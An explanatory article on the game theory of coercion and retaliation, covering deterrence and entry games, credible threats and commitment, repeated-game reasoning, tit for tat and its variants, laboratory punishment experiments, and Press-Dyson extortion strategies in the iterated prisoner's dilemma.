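# Why it can be rational to resist and retaliate against ruthless rivals

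## The problem: fighting back costs more than giving in

Coercion is the use of force or threats to take something from another party or change what it does. Muggers can coerce pedestrians, and firms, neighbouring states and animals that want the same territory can coerce one another. The target can yield, giving the coercer what it wants, or resist. Resisting often does the target more harm than losing what is at stake would. A shop that starts a price war against a new competitor may lose more money than it would by sharing the customers, and a country that goes to war over a border district may spend far more than it could ever recover from the district.

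When fighting back costs more than giving in, a target that cares only about its own costs and gains should yield, and a coercer that knows this should take whatever it likes. Yet people, animals and governments do fight back, sometimes over small things, and many would-be coercers leave them alone because they expect resistance. Economists, biologists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether resisting is a mistake or benefits the one who resists. Their main tool is game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

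### The deterrence game

A game with two moves is enough to show the difficulty. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021) describes a meeting between the owner of something useful, such as food or a tool, and a passer-by who could take it. The passer-by, called the coercer, moves first and either takes the good or leaves it alone. If the coercer takes it, the owner, called the target, either yields or fights, and the game ends.

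Let the good be worth v = 4 to either side. If the coercer leaves it alone, the coercer gets 0 and the target keeps 4. If the coercer takes it and the target yields, the coercer gets 4 and the target gets 0. If the target fights, each side gets −c, where c = 2. That −2 is an average. In Berger and De Silva's version, each fighter has an even chance of ending up with the good, and that chance is worth 2, so each must lose 4 from the fight itself. In the table, the coercer's payoff comes first.

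| | Target would yield | Target would fight |
|---|---|---|
| Coercer takes | 4, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Coercer leaves alone | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |

Economics students learn this structure as the "entry game". In Osborne's textbook version (2004, *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*), a challenger decides whether to enter and an incumbent decides whether to fight. The challenger might be a firm facing a monopolist, a politician seeking the party leadership, or an animal competing for a mate. Osborne's numbers differ from those above, but each player ranks the three outcomes in the same order as before.

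The same model can cover both firms and animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that many theorists want the theory to apply to any kind of agent, including bees and countries, so they define a payoff as a record of what the agent consistently prefers, with no claim about its thoughts or feelings. Under this definition, someone who would rather fight than lose the good gets a higher payoff from fighting, so their decision to fight is not a puzzle. The puzzle arises when payoffs measure material results such as money, land, safety or offspring.

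### Solving the game from the last move

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, which means working out what the last player will do and then reasoning back to the start. The target moves last, after the coercer has taken the good, so the target can no longer keep its original 4. It can yield and get 0 or fight and get −2, so it yields. The coercer can predict this, so it takes the good, because taking gets it 4 and leaving the target alone gets it 0.

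*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) discusses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum, say 4 euros, and a responder either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. A responder who is offered 1 euro chooses between 1 euro and nothing. Backward induction predicts that the responder will accept, and that the proposer will therefore offer 1 euro or nothing. In laboratory experiments, however, responders often turn down very unequal offers. Akdeniz and van Veelen attribute this to a desire to get even rather than to confusion, since the subjects know that rejecting an offer costs them money. The experiments show that people fight back at a cost to themselves, but not whether it is wise to do so.

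### An equilibrium that rests on an empty threat

Backward induction gives one solution, but the game has another that looks much better for the target. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own plan. "Take" and "yield" form one equilibrium, and "leave alone" and "would fight" form another. If the target would fight, the coercer gets −2 by taking the good and 0 by leaving it alone, so it has no reason to take. If the coercer leaves the good alone, the target gets 4 whatever it planned to do, so it has no reason to change its plan either. This second equilibrium is successful deterrence, meaning that the prospect of a harmful response prevents the act.

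The target loses nothing by planning to fight, but only because it never has to carry out the plan. Osborne supposes that coercers occasionally take by mistake or as an experiment. The target must then choose between yielding, which gives it 0, and fighting, which gives it −2, so it does better to yield. Coercers who saw this happen would no longer stay away.

Game theorists rule out equilibria of this sort by requiring subgame perfection, which means that each player's plan must be best at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. A "subgame" is whatever remains of the game after a given series of moves. In the subgame that follows "take", only the target moves, and it does better by yielding than by fighting. "Take, yield" is therefore the only subgame perfect equilibrium, and "leave alone, would fight" is ruled out.

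A threat is credible if its maker would have reason to carry it out when the time came. The target's threat to fight is not credible, and announcing it beforehand doesn't change that, as Osborne notes of the incumbent in the entry game. A commitment, meaning anything that fixes the response in advance, would help. If the target could remove its own option to yield, the coercer would have to choose between −2 from a fight and 0 from leaving the good alone. It would leave the good alone and the target would keep its 4, so the target would gain from having fewer choices.

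The economist Thomas Schelling illustrates this in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, with an army that burns the bridge behind it. An enemy who might have counted on the army's retreat must now decide what to do about opponents who can only stand and fight. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev adds in *National Security Strategy* (2014) that the loss of the option must be visible to the opponent and irreversible. He gives the example of the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that retaliates automatically but does not tell the Americans about it, so the machine cannot deter them.

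Some threats are credible by themselves. Schelling remarks that when Churchill promised to fight on the beaches, nobody supposed that he had stayed up all night checking whether this was the right policy. Declaring war on Germany over Poland was a different kind of decision. Others usually believe that a country would defend its homeland, but it must work to persuade them that it would fight for somewhere else. In the deterrence game, the target's threat is credible by itself if its payoff from fighting is above 0. At exactly 0, the target is indifferent between fighting and giving in. Osborne shows that both equilibria are subgame perfect in this case for a similar variant of the entry game.

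### How likely does a fight have to be?

So far the coercer has known for certain what the target would do. Now suppose it only has an estimate, and puts the probability of a fight at q. If it takes, it gets 4 with probability 1 − q and −2 with probability q:

4(1 − q) − 2q = 4 − 6q

Leaving the good alone brings 0. The two are equal when q = 4/6, or 2/3. In general, v(1 − q) − cq is zero when

q\* = v/(v + c)

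The coercer does better to stay away if the probability of a fight is any higher than this, and to take if it is any lower. If it expects a fight half the time, taking has an average payoff of 1; if it expects one three times in four, the average payoff is −0.5. Because the coercer is weighing a gamble, this calculation depends on the sizes of the payoffs, whereas backward induction needed only their order.

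Deterrence can therefore work even when retaliation isn't certain. The worse the fight would be, the less likely retaliation has to be. Raising c from 2 to 12, for example, lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/4. Schelling points out that the harm to the threatener need not matter much, provided the other side believes the threat. Pedestrians stop trucks by walking out in front of them, although a collision would hurt the pedestrian far more than the driver.

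But it is hard to make the coercer believe that the target will fight. Both sides lose the same amount from a fight in this game, so the more the coercer has to fear from one, the more reason the target has to avoid it. With c = 12, the target would lose 12 by fighting. A coercer who reasons by backward induction puts the chance of a fight at zero for any positive c. To put it at 2/3 instead, the coercer must be unsure what the target is like or what constrains it, perhaps because of the target's reputation, which is what others believe about it based on its past conduct.

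### Deterring and compelling

The target in this game wants to deter the coercer from doing something. Schelling introduced the word "compellence" for threats meant to make someone give something up or change what they are doing. The two kinds of threat differ in who has to move first. A side that wants to deter prepares and waits, indefinitely if need be, and the opponent decides whether to start a clash. To compel, a side usually has to start doing something harmful and keep it up until the opponent gives way. It also has to set a deadline, or the opponent can put off complying forever.

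In one of Schelling's cases, from June 1945, French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against their allies' wishes. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The army depended on those supplies, and it withdrew. Truman did not have to threaten anything that might have started a fight.

Demanding money under threat is compellence, and the coercer has its own credibility problem. Slantchev observes that a threat burdens its maker only when it fails, because only then does the maker have to carry it out. A kidnapper whose demand the family refuses gains no money by harming the hostage. The coercer must also convince the target that it will stop if the target complies. Schelling notes that any coercive threat needs such an assurance, and that ordinary blackmailers find it troublesome. Someone told "Stay where you are and I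 won't shoot" can see the promise being kept as each hour passes, but "Pay me and I won't come back" is much harder to demonstrate in advance.

Deterrence is also vulnerable to what Schelling and Slantchev both call salami tactics. The coercer takes so little at a time that no single loss seems worth a fight, and the target eventually loses everything without ever reaching the point at which it had planned to resist.

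### Resisting and retaliating

Much of the literature, including Berger and De Silva's paper, uses "retaliation" for any costly response to an attack. It helps to distinguish resisting, which means refusing a demand or fighting for what the coercer is taking, from retaliating, which means harming the coercer in return for harm already done.

Resistance may save the good, so a threat to resist can be credible by itself if the target values the good enough or has a strong enough chance of winning. Pure retaliation recovers nothing. Suppose the target has already yielded and could now give up 1 to inflict a loss of 3 on the coercer. It would end with −1 instead of 0, no matter how much the coercer lost. In a single encounter, then, retaliation always leaves a target worse off if it counts only its own material results. Any benefit has to come from what the coercer, or someone else, expects beforehand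 or does afterwards.

### Later encounters and natural selection

One way to account for later consequences is to assume the parties meet repeatedly. Game theorists then use a discount factor, δ (delta), which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next encounter relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, a good worth 4 is worth 3.6 now if kept in the next encounter and 3.24 if kept in the one after. A target that expects to keep the good in every encounter, starting with this one and with no fixed end, values the series at 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. With δ = 0.5, the series is worth only 8.

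The discount factor can represent patience or the probability of another encounter. Akdeniz and van Veelen caution that, when it represents the probability of another encounter, the discount factor for serious conflicts can be low even between two people who meet every day, because they may face a serious conflict of interest only once in many years.

Biologists instead ask which behaviour would spread through a population over generations. Their central concept is the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Once such a strategy is common, no rare alternative can displace it by natural selection. The review *Game theory in biology* traces the concept to a 1973 paper by John Maynard Smith and George Price, and describes the method as comparing a "resident" strategy, which almost everyone follows, with a rare mutant.

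Apply this to a population whose members sometimes play the coercer and sometimes the target. If everyone takes and everyone yields, a mutant that fights gets −2 where the others get 0, and a mutant that respects property gets 0 where the others get 4. Neither can spread, and Berger and De Silva find that take-and-yield is the only ESS of the game. Now start instead with a population in which everyone leaves others' goods alone and would fight for their own. Yielders can creep in, because nobody ever puts them to the test and they do exactly as well as fighters. Once fighters make up less than 2/3 of the targets, taking pays, and respect for property collapses. The flaw is the same one that subgame perfection exposed: nothing maintains a readiness to fight that is never used. (Berger and De Silva go on to show that deterrence can sometimes evolve and persist all the same, without meeting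 the strict ESS standard.)

### Four senses of "rational"

Whether fighting back is rational depends partly on what "rational" means, and writers on the subject use the word in at least four ways.

The narrowest standard of rationality concerns the *best act now*: once the coercer has taken the good, which action leaves the target better off from here? Backward induction applies this standard at each step, and it is close to what economists usually mean by rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an economically rational player as one who can assess outcomes, work out the paths to them and choose the actions that lead to the outcome it most prefers, given what the others do. By this standard, the target in the deterrence game should yield.

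A target might instead look for the best policy over time, and judge a rule such as "always fight a taker" by its total results, including the encounters where following it turns out badly. The game theorist Robert Aumann, in *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality*, distinguishes choosing a rule this way from choosing the best act in each encounter. Heller and Winter (2015), in *Rule Rationality*, study the strategic advantages of a rule of thumb that treats several games alike, when opponents may be able to observe that a player follows it.

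We can also ask which *disposition* is best to have. Unlike a policy, which a player can reconsider, a disposition is a settled part of its character. It can benefit the player even in a single meeting if the coercer can detect it. Schelling borrows an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist carries explosives in his jacket pocket and the London police leave him alone because they believe he would set them off if they tried to arrest him. Akdeniz and van Veelen call such behaviour "rationally irrational" because the act harms whoever performs it, but being committed to it benefits them. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes the act itself rational. David Gauthier held in early work that if it is good for us to be disposed to fulfil our threats, it is rational to fulfil them. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, accepts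 that the disposition could be good for us but denies that this makes it rational to fulfil the threats.

The last sense is *highest reproductive success*, which requires no reasoning. If animals that tend to defend their territory leave more descendants than animals that don't, the tendency spreads. Reproductive success also doesn't measure how well an individual's life goes. A quick temper could have helped a person's ancestors keep their land and still make that person miserable.

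### Ruthless rivals and undeterrable ones

A ruthless rival here is one that considers only its own gains and losses. It feels no sympathy or shame, and it does not care whether the target deserves the good. It keeps a promise to go away only if leaving is in its interest. The coercer in the deterrence game is ruthless in this sense because it considers only its payoffs of 4, 0 and −2.

Such a rival is frightening, but threats can deter it. The same calculation that makes it ruthless also makes it stay away whenever it puts the chance of a fight above 2/3. Schelling makes a similar point about the Soviet leadership. He argues that the United States could threaten almost anything it wanted to if the Kremlin believed the threats, knew its own interests, and would not destroy its country out of obstinacy.

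Some rivals cannot be deterred. A rival may want the good, or the fight, so badly that it would rather fight than stay away. If the coercer's payoff from a fight were 1 instead of −2, it would try to take the good even if it were certain that the target would resist. Or the rival may be unable to respond to threats at all. Schelling writes that a threat cannot work on someone who "cannot hear you, or cannot understand you, or cannot control himself", and gives the example of Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister in the early 1950s, who apparently did not take in warnings from British and American diplomats. Fighting a rival that cannot be deterred makes sense only if the target saves at least as much as it loses by fighting, or if other, more calculating rivals are watching.

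It can be hard to tell a calculating coercer from one who would carry out a threat regardless of self-interest, and the calculating coercer has good reason to blur the difference. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling thought this was a performance, and possibly a useful one, because a leader who could convince others that the rockets would fly automatically would not need to convince them that firing them was in Soviet interests.

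## Meeting the same rival again: fighting as an investment

If a target meets a rival only once, fighting brings losses now and no gains later. But many rivals return. A shop faces the same competitor every month, and a farmer may have the same neighbour for decades. If fighting today changes what the rival does in later encounters, the target can treat its losses as an investment and ask whether the later gains are large enough to justify them.

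### When one surrender leads to many

Suppose the same coercer and target play the deterrence game repeatedly, and there is no encounter that both know is the last. A known ending could make the argument fail. As before, the good is worth v = 4 and each side loses c = 2 in a fight. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games*, a chapter of lecture notes, examines a pair of plans for the entry game that also works here. The coercer takes the good only if the target has yielded before. The target fights unless it has yielded before, in which case it always yields. If the target yields once, it therefore loses the good in every later encounter.

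These plans are subgame perfect if, after any possible history, no player could gain by departing from its plan once and then returning to it. We need to check two kinds of history.

If the target has never yielded, the coercer expects a fight, so it stays away. Suppose it takes the good anyway, by mistake or to test the target. Yielding gives the target 0 now and 0 in every later encounter. Fighting costs c now, but the target then keeps the good in every later encounter. Fighting is at least as good as yielding if

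−c + δv/(1 − δ) ≥ 0

Multiplying by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ c/(c + v)

which is 2/6, or 1/3, in the example.

If the target has already yielded, the coercer will keep coming back whatever the target does. The target would lose 2 by fighting and change nothing, so it yields, and the coercer's best move is to take.

The threat to fight is therefore credible whenever δ is at least 1/3. With δ = 0.9, the target loses 2 by fighting but protects future goods worth 36, for a net gain of 34. With δ = 0.5 the net gain is only 2, and with δ = 0.3 there is a net loss of about 0.3. The target fights because it now has future goods to lose after the coercer has taken the current one, so it need not feel angry or enjoy fighting.

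Raising c, the loss from fighting, from 2 to 12 makes the coercer easier to deter, but the discount factor the target needs for fighting to be worthwhile rises from 1/3 to 3/4. This threshold also depends on how much the target loses by surrendering. In the lecture notes' version, the incumbent gets 2 if the challenger stays out, 1 if it accommodates the challenger and −1 if it fights. It loses only 1 per encounter by accommodating, and the threshold is 2/3.

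Patience alone does not make fighting worthwhile. A target might value next year's good at 0.9 of this year's, yet have only a one-in-three chance of meeting the same coercer next year. Its δ is then 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, and it should yield.

### Rivals that come back after a fight

Real coercers may be stubborn or slow to learn. Suppose each fight deters the coercer for good with probability p, and otherwise the coercer returns and takes again. Fighting now pays if

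δpv/(1 − δ) > c

With δ = 0.9 the left-hand side is 36p, so p must exceed about 0.06. With δ = 0.5 it is 4p, so p must exceed 0.5.

If the first fight fails, the target faces the same choice as before, so a target that was right to fight once is right to fight again. With p = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, fighting once and then giving up is worth 1.6 on average. Fighting until the coercer gives up is worth about 8.4, although it takes ten fights on average.

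A patient target can therefore have good reason to fight a rival who is nearly undeterrable. If the rival is completely undeterrable, p is 0 and fighting is never worthwhile, however patient the target is. Usually the target doesn't know which kind of rival it has. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the rival is undeterrable, and that otherwise each fight would deter it with probability 0.2. The first fight then has a 0.1 chance of working, which is above the threshold of 0.056 at δ = 0.9. But each failure makes it more likely that the rival is undeterrable. After four failures, the next fight has a chance of about 0.058, still just above the threshold. After five, the chance is about 0.049, so the target should fight up to five times and then give up.

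The formula also assumes that the target lives to enjoy the result. Let s be the probability of surviving a fight, and let W be the present value of everything else the target would lose by dying, or by going bankrupt if it is a firm. Fighting then pays if

sδpv/(1 − δ) > c + (1 − s)W

Suppose W = 100 and δ = 0.9. If one fight is certain to deter the coercer, the target should fight only if its chance of survival is above 75%. If a fight has only a 10% chance of deterring the coercer, the target's chance of survival must be above 98%. So a small firm that could not survive a price war may be right to yield to a rival that a large firm should fight, even if the two firms are equally patient. But if yielding would also destroy the target, the target loses W either way, so the risk of losing W is no longer a reason to yield.

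### Permanent surrender is an equilibrium too

Repeated games usually have many equilibria. The folk theorem is, roughly, that if the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can produce any average payoffs the game makes possible, as long as each player gets more than it could secure against the other's most hostile play. In the deterrence game, the coercer can always secure 0 by staying away, and the target can always secure 0 by yielding. If both are patient enough, an equilibrium can therefore produce any possible pair of average payoffs in which each gets more than 0.

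They might, for example, settle into something like protection money. The coercer takes the good in every fourth encounter and the target yields. If the coercer takes it at any other time, the target fights. If the target ever fails to do so, the coercer takes the good in every encounter from then on. The coercer averages 1 and the target averages 3. With δ = 0.9, neither can gain by departing from this arrangement.

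Permanent surrender is also an equilibrium. If the coercer always takes and the target always yields, whatever has happened before, then a target that fights once loses 2 and the coercer still comes back, because it expects the target to yield next time. In the earlier formula, p is 0, even though the coercer may be capable of learning. This equilibrium exists at every discount factor because it repeats the solution of the single encounter.

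A similar problem arises in *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement*, which models enforcers who can punish producers or attack one another. Under certain conditions the model has an equilibrium in which all producers cooperate, but it always has another in which enforcers never punish and always attack.

Repetition therefore makes resistance possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two pairs of rivals with identical payoffs and equal patience could end up with opposite arrangements because they started with different expectations. If a rival expects its target to surrender, the target has to change that expectation before it can gain from fighting.

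### Grim trigger and tit for tat

In many relationships, each party can harm or help the other. Game theorists usually study these with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the lecture notes' version, each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. A player gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect in a single encounter.

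A player using *grim trigger* cooperates until anyone defects, and then defects for ever. Against such a player, cooperating brings a payoff of 5 in every round, while defecting brings 6 once and 1 in every later round. Yildiz shows in *Infinitely Repeated Games* that cooperating is better if the discount factor δ is above 1/5. The threat is credible because once each player expects the other to defect, defecting is the best reply.

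A player using *tit for tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The strategy won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton then examined it in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981). According to the Ford School's *Robert Axelrod on the evolution of cooperation*, they asked whether a strategy does well against varied opponents, is stable once common, and can get started at all. They found tit for tat evolutionarily stable. But players who always cooperate do just as well as tit-for-tat players while everyone is cooperating, so they can gradually spread, just as yielders can in a population of fighters.

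### How one misread move starts a feud

Tit for tat works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose two farmers, Ann and Ben, share an irrigation ditch. Every season, each farmer either clears their own stretch (cooperates) or neglects it (defects), with the payoffs above. Both use tit for tat and have always cooperated. One season, a storm blocks Ben's stretch after he clears it, and Ann concludes that he neglected it.

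The next season Ann defects in return, while Ben, who saw her cooperate, cooperates. Ann gets 6 and Ben gets 0. The season after that, Ben retaliates, while Ann copies his last move and cooperates, so Ben gets 6 and Ann gets 0. They keep taking turns punishing each other, and each averages about 3 a season instead of 5. Each believes they are only responding to the other. A second mistake might restore the peace, or it might leave both defecting every season and getting 1 each.

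Ben would do better to ignore Ann's first defection. With δ = 0.9, cooperating at that point would restore the peace and bring him 5 every season, worth 50 in all, while retaliating would bring him 6, 0, 6, 0 and so on, worth about 32. A patient player would rather not carry out the threat that tit for tat depends on. For this reason, according to MIT OpenCourseWare, two patient players using tit for tat are in a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame perfect one.

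Players using *generous tit for tat* forgive some defections at random, and they can forgive most of them and still deter defection. Defecting gains a player 1 now. If the other player retaliates with probability r, the defector loses an average of 5r in the next round, because the other's cooperation is always worth 5 (the difference between 5 and 0, or between 6 and 1). Defecting therefore brings no net gain as long as 5δr is at least 1, so with δ = 0.9 retaliating against about 22% of defections is enough. If Ann and Ben each retaliated a quarter of the time, one misreading would lead on average to only a third of a defection. But a rival who can't be deterred can exploit this generosity. Against someone who always defects, a player who retaliates a quarter of the time averages 0.25 a round, while a tit-for-tat player soon gets 1.

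*Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a strategy called CORE for recovering from errors without forgiving at random. Its user keeps a count that rises by one, up to a threshold, when both players make the same move and falls by one when they don't. The player cooperates only when the count is at the threshold, and a mismatch at that point resets the count to zero. Because joint defection counts as a match, both players defect for the same few rounds after an error and then start cooperating again.

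Zhang and colleagues prove that CORE is an equilibrium if the threshold is at least the cost of cooperating divided by the net gain from mutual cooperation. In the farmers' game that ratio is 1/(5 − 1) = 1/4, so a threshold of 1 is enough. The table shows what would happen in the seasons after Ann's mistake under each strategy, with Ann's payoff first.

| Strategy both use | 1st season | 2nd season | 3rd season | 4th season |
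|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Tit for tat | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |
| CORE, threshold 1 | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

In simulated contests between pairs of strategies, CORE did better than tit for tat, mainly because tit-for-tat players lose a lot to errors when they meet each other. With a threshold of 3, though, CORE lost to players who always defect. Higher thresholds reversed that result but also slowed recovery from mistakes.

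### Feuds in the laboratory

People also feud in games where the rules leave them nothing to gain from it. In *I Dare You to Punish Me* (Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2012), 96 students played in groups of four. Each student started with €20 and chose whether to put €1 into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the four. The students could then fine one another over five rounds. Every €0.10 spent on a fine took €0.30 from the person fined, and everyone could see who had fined whom. The students did this three times, each time with new partners. Another 42 students played a similar game in pairs.

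The researchers counted a vendetta whenever one student fined another, the other retaliated and the first fined them again. They found 71 vendettas in the groups, about one per group each time the game was played, but only 12 among the pairs. The vendettas in the groups lasted almost four rounds on average, and 46% of them stopped only because the rounds ran out. Students who took part in vendettas earned €10.44 on average, compared with €17.05 for those who never did.

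When the first fine was by a student who had contributed to the pool against one who had not, a vendetta followed only 23% of the time. After other first fines, such as one contributor fining another, it followed about half the time. In the later rounds, being fined in one round consistently made a student more likely to fine the other person back in the next. Like Ann and Ben, many of these students were responding to the most recent attack. About 10 of the 96 were more patient and spent heavily on fines in what they had guessed would be the last round, when the victim could no longer retaliate. They were often avenging fines from much earlier.

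The difference in earnings doesn't measure exactly what retaliation cost, because some students happened to be attacked more than others. Retaliation could also achieve little in this design, because students made only one decision about the pool before the fines began and never met the same people again. Hitting back could at most discourage further fines in the few rounds that remained. Contributions did rise, from 48% in the first game to 72% in the third, and Fehl and colleagues think this was probably because students fined non-contributors so heavily in the first round of fines. The long exchanges that followed mostly lost the participants money.

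### Withholding cooperation and paying to do harm

A player can respond to a defector by refusing to cooperate, or by giving up points to make the defector lose some. *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) compared these responses among 104 people who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. After each round there was a 75% chance of another. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the partner 2 points in one version and 3 in another. A player who defected gained 1 point, and the partner lost 1. In some sessions players had a third option, punishment, in which they lost 1 point and the partner lost 4.

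The option to punish raised cooperation from 21% to 52% of decisions in the first version and from 43% to 60% in the second. But average earnings did not change significantly, because the losses from punishment cancelled out the gains from cooperation. The people who punished most tended to earn least, and in the first version the five highest earners never punished. After a partner defected, high earners tended to defect in return and low earners tended to punish, so the difference in earnings was not just due to punishers meeting worse partners.

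The investment formula helps explain this. With a 75% chance of another round, players could expect three more on average. A player who punished instead of defecting gave up 2 points, the 1 used to punish and the 1 that defecting would have earned. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation was worth 1 point a round in the first version and 2 in the second. Punishment was therefore worthwhile only if, compared with defecting, it raised the chance of restoring cooperation by at least 67 percentage points in the first version and 33 in the second. But it usually failed to restore cooperation, and it sometimes provoked punishment in return.

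Punishment should benefit the punisher more if relationships last longer and defectors respond to it. *When Punishment Pays* (Roberts, 2013) models defectors who switch to cooperating once fines make defecting unprofitable. In typical laboratory games for groups of three, where each unit spent on punishment costs the defector three units, Roberts calculates that the punisher gets back six units for every unit spent. Others in the group also benefit without spending anything, so the model predicts a lasting mixture of punishers and people who leave the punishing to them.

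The case for fighting as an investment depends on whether people who are punished start to cooperate. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, tested this with 120 people in games of 50 rounds, long enough for punishment to bring later benefits. Punishing was a separate step, so players didn't have to give up a chance to cooperate in order to punish. For 1 unit, "strong" players could take 4 from a partner, while "weak" players could take only 1. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated. Punishing them as well didn't help further, and sometimes made things worse. When a strong player punished a defector and then cooperated, the defector punished them in return more than a fifth of the time. The experimenters saw no such retaliation against weak players.

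So withholding cooperation has several advantages over paying to do harm. It saves the cost of cooperating, which gives a player an immediate reason to carry out the threat. It also leaves the other player with less to avenge. Its main weakness is that in a group, a player who stops contributing hurts everyone, not just the defector. A fine can single out one person, which may partly explain why the students in Fehl and colleagues' groups used fines so much more than those in pairs did.

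Evolutionary models of pairs support the same conclusion. In the simulations in *Direct Reciprocity with Costly Punishment* (Rand, Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2009), natural selection favoured generous tit for tat over strategies that use costly punishment. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) studies very long relationships between players who respond only to the other's last move. No equilibrium had players punishing each other, but the option to punish made cooperative equilibria easier to sustain, since a player who expects punishment has less to gain from defecting. Players in such an equilibrium never have to carry out the threat, which spares them the losses from punishing but again raises doubt about whether they would follow through.

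These results concern partners who have something to offer each other. The owner in the deterrence game has no cooperation to withhold, because the passer-by only wants the good. As Berger and De Silva point out, retaliation in their model is separate from any decision about whether to cooperate. Dreber and colleagues themselves suggest that costly punishment may have evolved to force others into submission, and Bone and colleagues let players sit out any round so that strong players could not coerce weak ones. When Truman wanted French troops out of Italy, he could stop their supplies, but a target whose rival needs nothing from it has to fight or yield.

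## Resisting a rival who always takes the larger share

The passer-by in the deterrence game wants only the good, but many coercers need the target to keep cooperating. Milinski (2021) suggests in *Extortion* that supermarket chains push down the prices they pay farmers, yet the chains still need those farmers to produce food. A coercer in this position gains most by leaving the target just enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

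Theorists used to assume that no simple strategy could impose such a split in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved otherwise. In their main example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let P stand for the payoff from mutual defection, here 1. Whatever the other player does, one player can guarantee that over a long game

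own average score − P = χ × (other's average score − P)

where χ (chi) is a number that the player chooses. With χ = 3, the player gains three times as much as the other from any improvement on mutual defection. A strategy with χ above 1 is *extortionate*, and a player who uses one is an extortioner.

Extortionate strategies are a type of *zero-determinant strategy*, which fixes a linear relation between the two players' scores. Tit for tat is the fair zero-determinant strategy, with χ = 1. Other zero-determinant strategies let a player set the opponent's score at any chosen value between 1 and 3, but Press and Dyson show that players cannot set their own scores this way.

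### How the extortioner controls the ratio

An extortioner needs to remember only the previous round. A *memory-one strategy* sets the player's probability of cooperating in the next round for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous one. The table gives Press and Dyson's example for χ = 3. In each pair, the extortioner comes first. The last column shows the extortioner's gain over P in the previous round minus three times the target's gain, or (extortioner's points − 1) − 3 × (target's points − 1).

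| Last round | Points | Chance that extortioner cooperates next | Change in extortioner's cooperation | Excess over the 3:1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 22/26 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only extortioner cooperated | 0, 5 | 13/26 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only target cooperated | 5, 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth column, cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0. After mutual cooperation, for example, the extortioner's cooperation goes from 1 to an average of 22/26, a change of −4/26. In every row, the change equals the excess divided by 26. The extortioner cooperates more after getting more than its chosen ratio and less after getting less.

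Over a long game, these changes add up to the difference between the extortioner's last move and its first, which is never more than 1. Averaged over thousands of rounds, the change is practically zero, so the average excess must be too. The extortioner's average gain over P is therefore three times the target's, however the target plays. Press and Dyson proved this differently, using a matrix determinant that equals zero, which gave the family its name. They also showed that a target gains nothing by remembering more than one round.

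Suppose the target cooperates every time. The extortioner switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 4/26 and switches back with probability 7/26, so on average it cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The target gets 3 in those rounds and 0 in the other four, an average of about 1.91. The extortioner gets 3 in the seven rounds and 5 in the other four, an average of about 3.73. Both do better than if both always defected, but the target gets much less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, and the extortioner gets more.

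The extortioner can raise its score against such a target to nearly 4.33 by choosing a larger χ. But the target's score then falls towards 1, which leaves it less reason to cooperate.

### Why a target yields to a fixed extortioner

In this game, a target yields by cooperating every time and resists by withholding some of its cooperation. If the extortioner never changes its strategy, the two scores rise and fall together, so the target can lower the extortioner's score only by lowering its own. The target averages 1.91 a round by yielding, which is its highest possible score. If it cooperates in a random half of the rounds, it averages 1.52 and the extortioner averages 2.56. That is 0.39 less for the target and 1.16 less for the extortioner than if the target had yielded. If the target always defects, both average 1.

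Press and Dyson say that an extortioner can leave its strategy running unattended against a target that simply adjusts its play to raise its own score. In their simulations with an extortion factor of χ = 5, targets that improved their strategies by small steps always ended up cooperating fully, which gave the extortioner its highest possible score.

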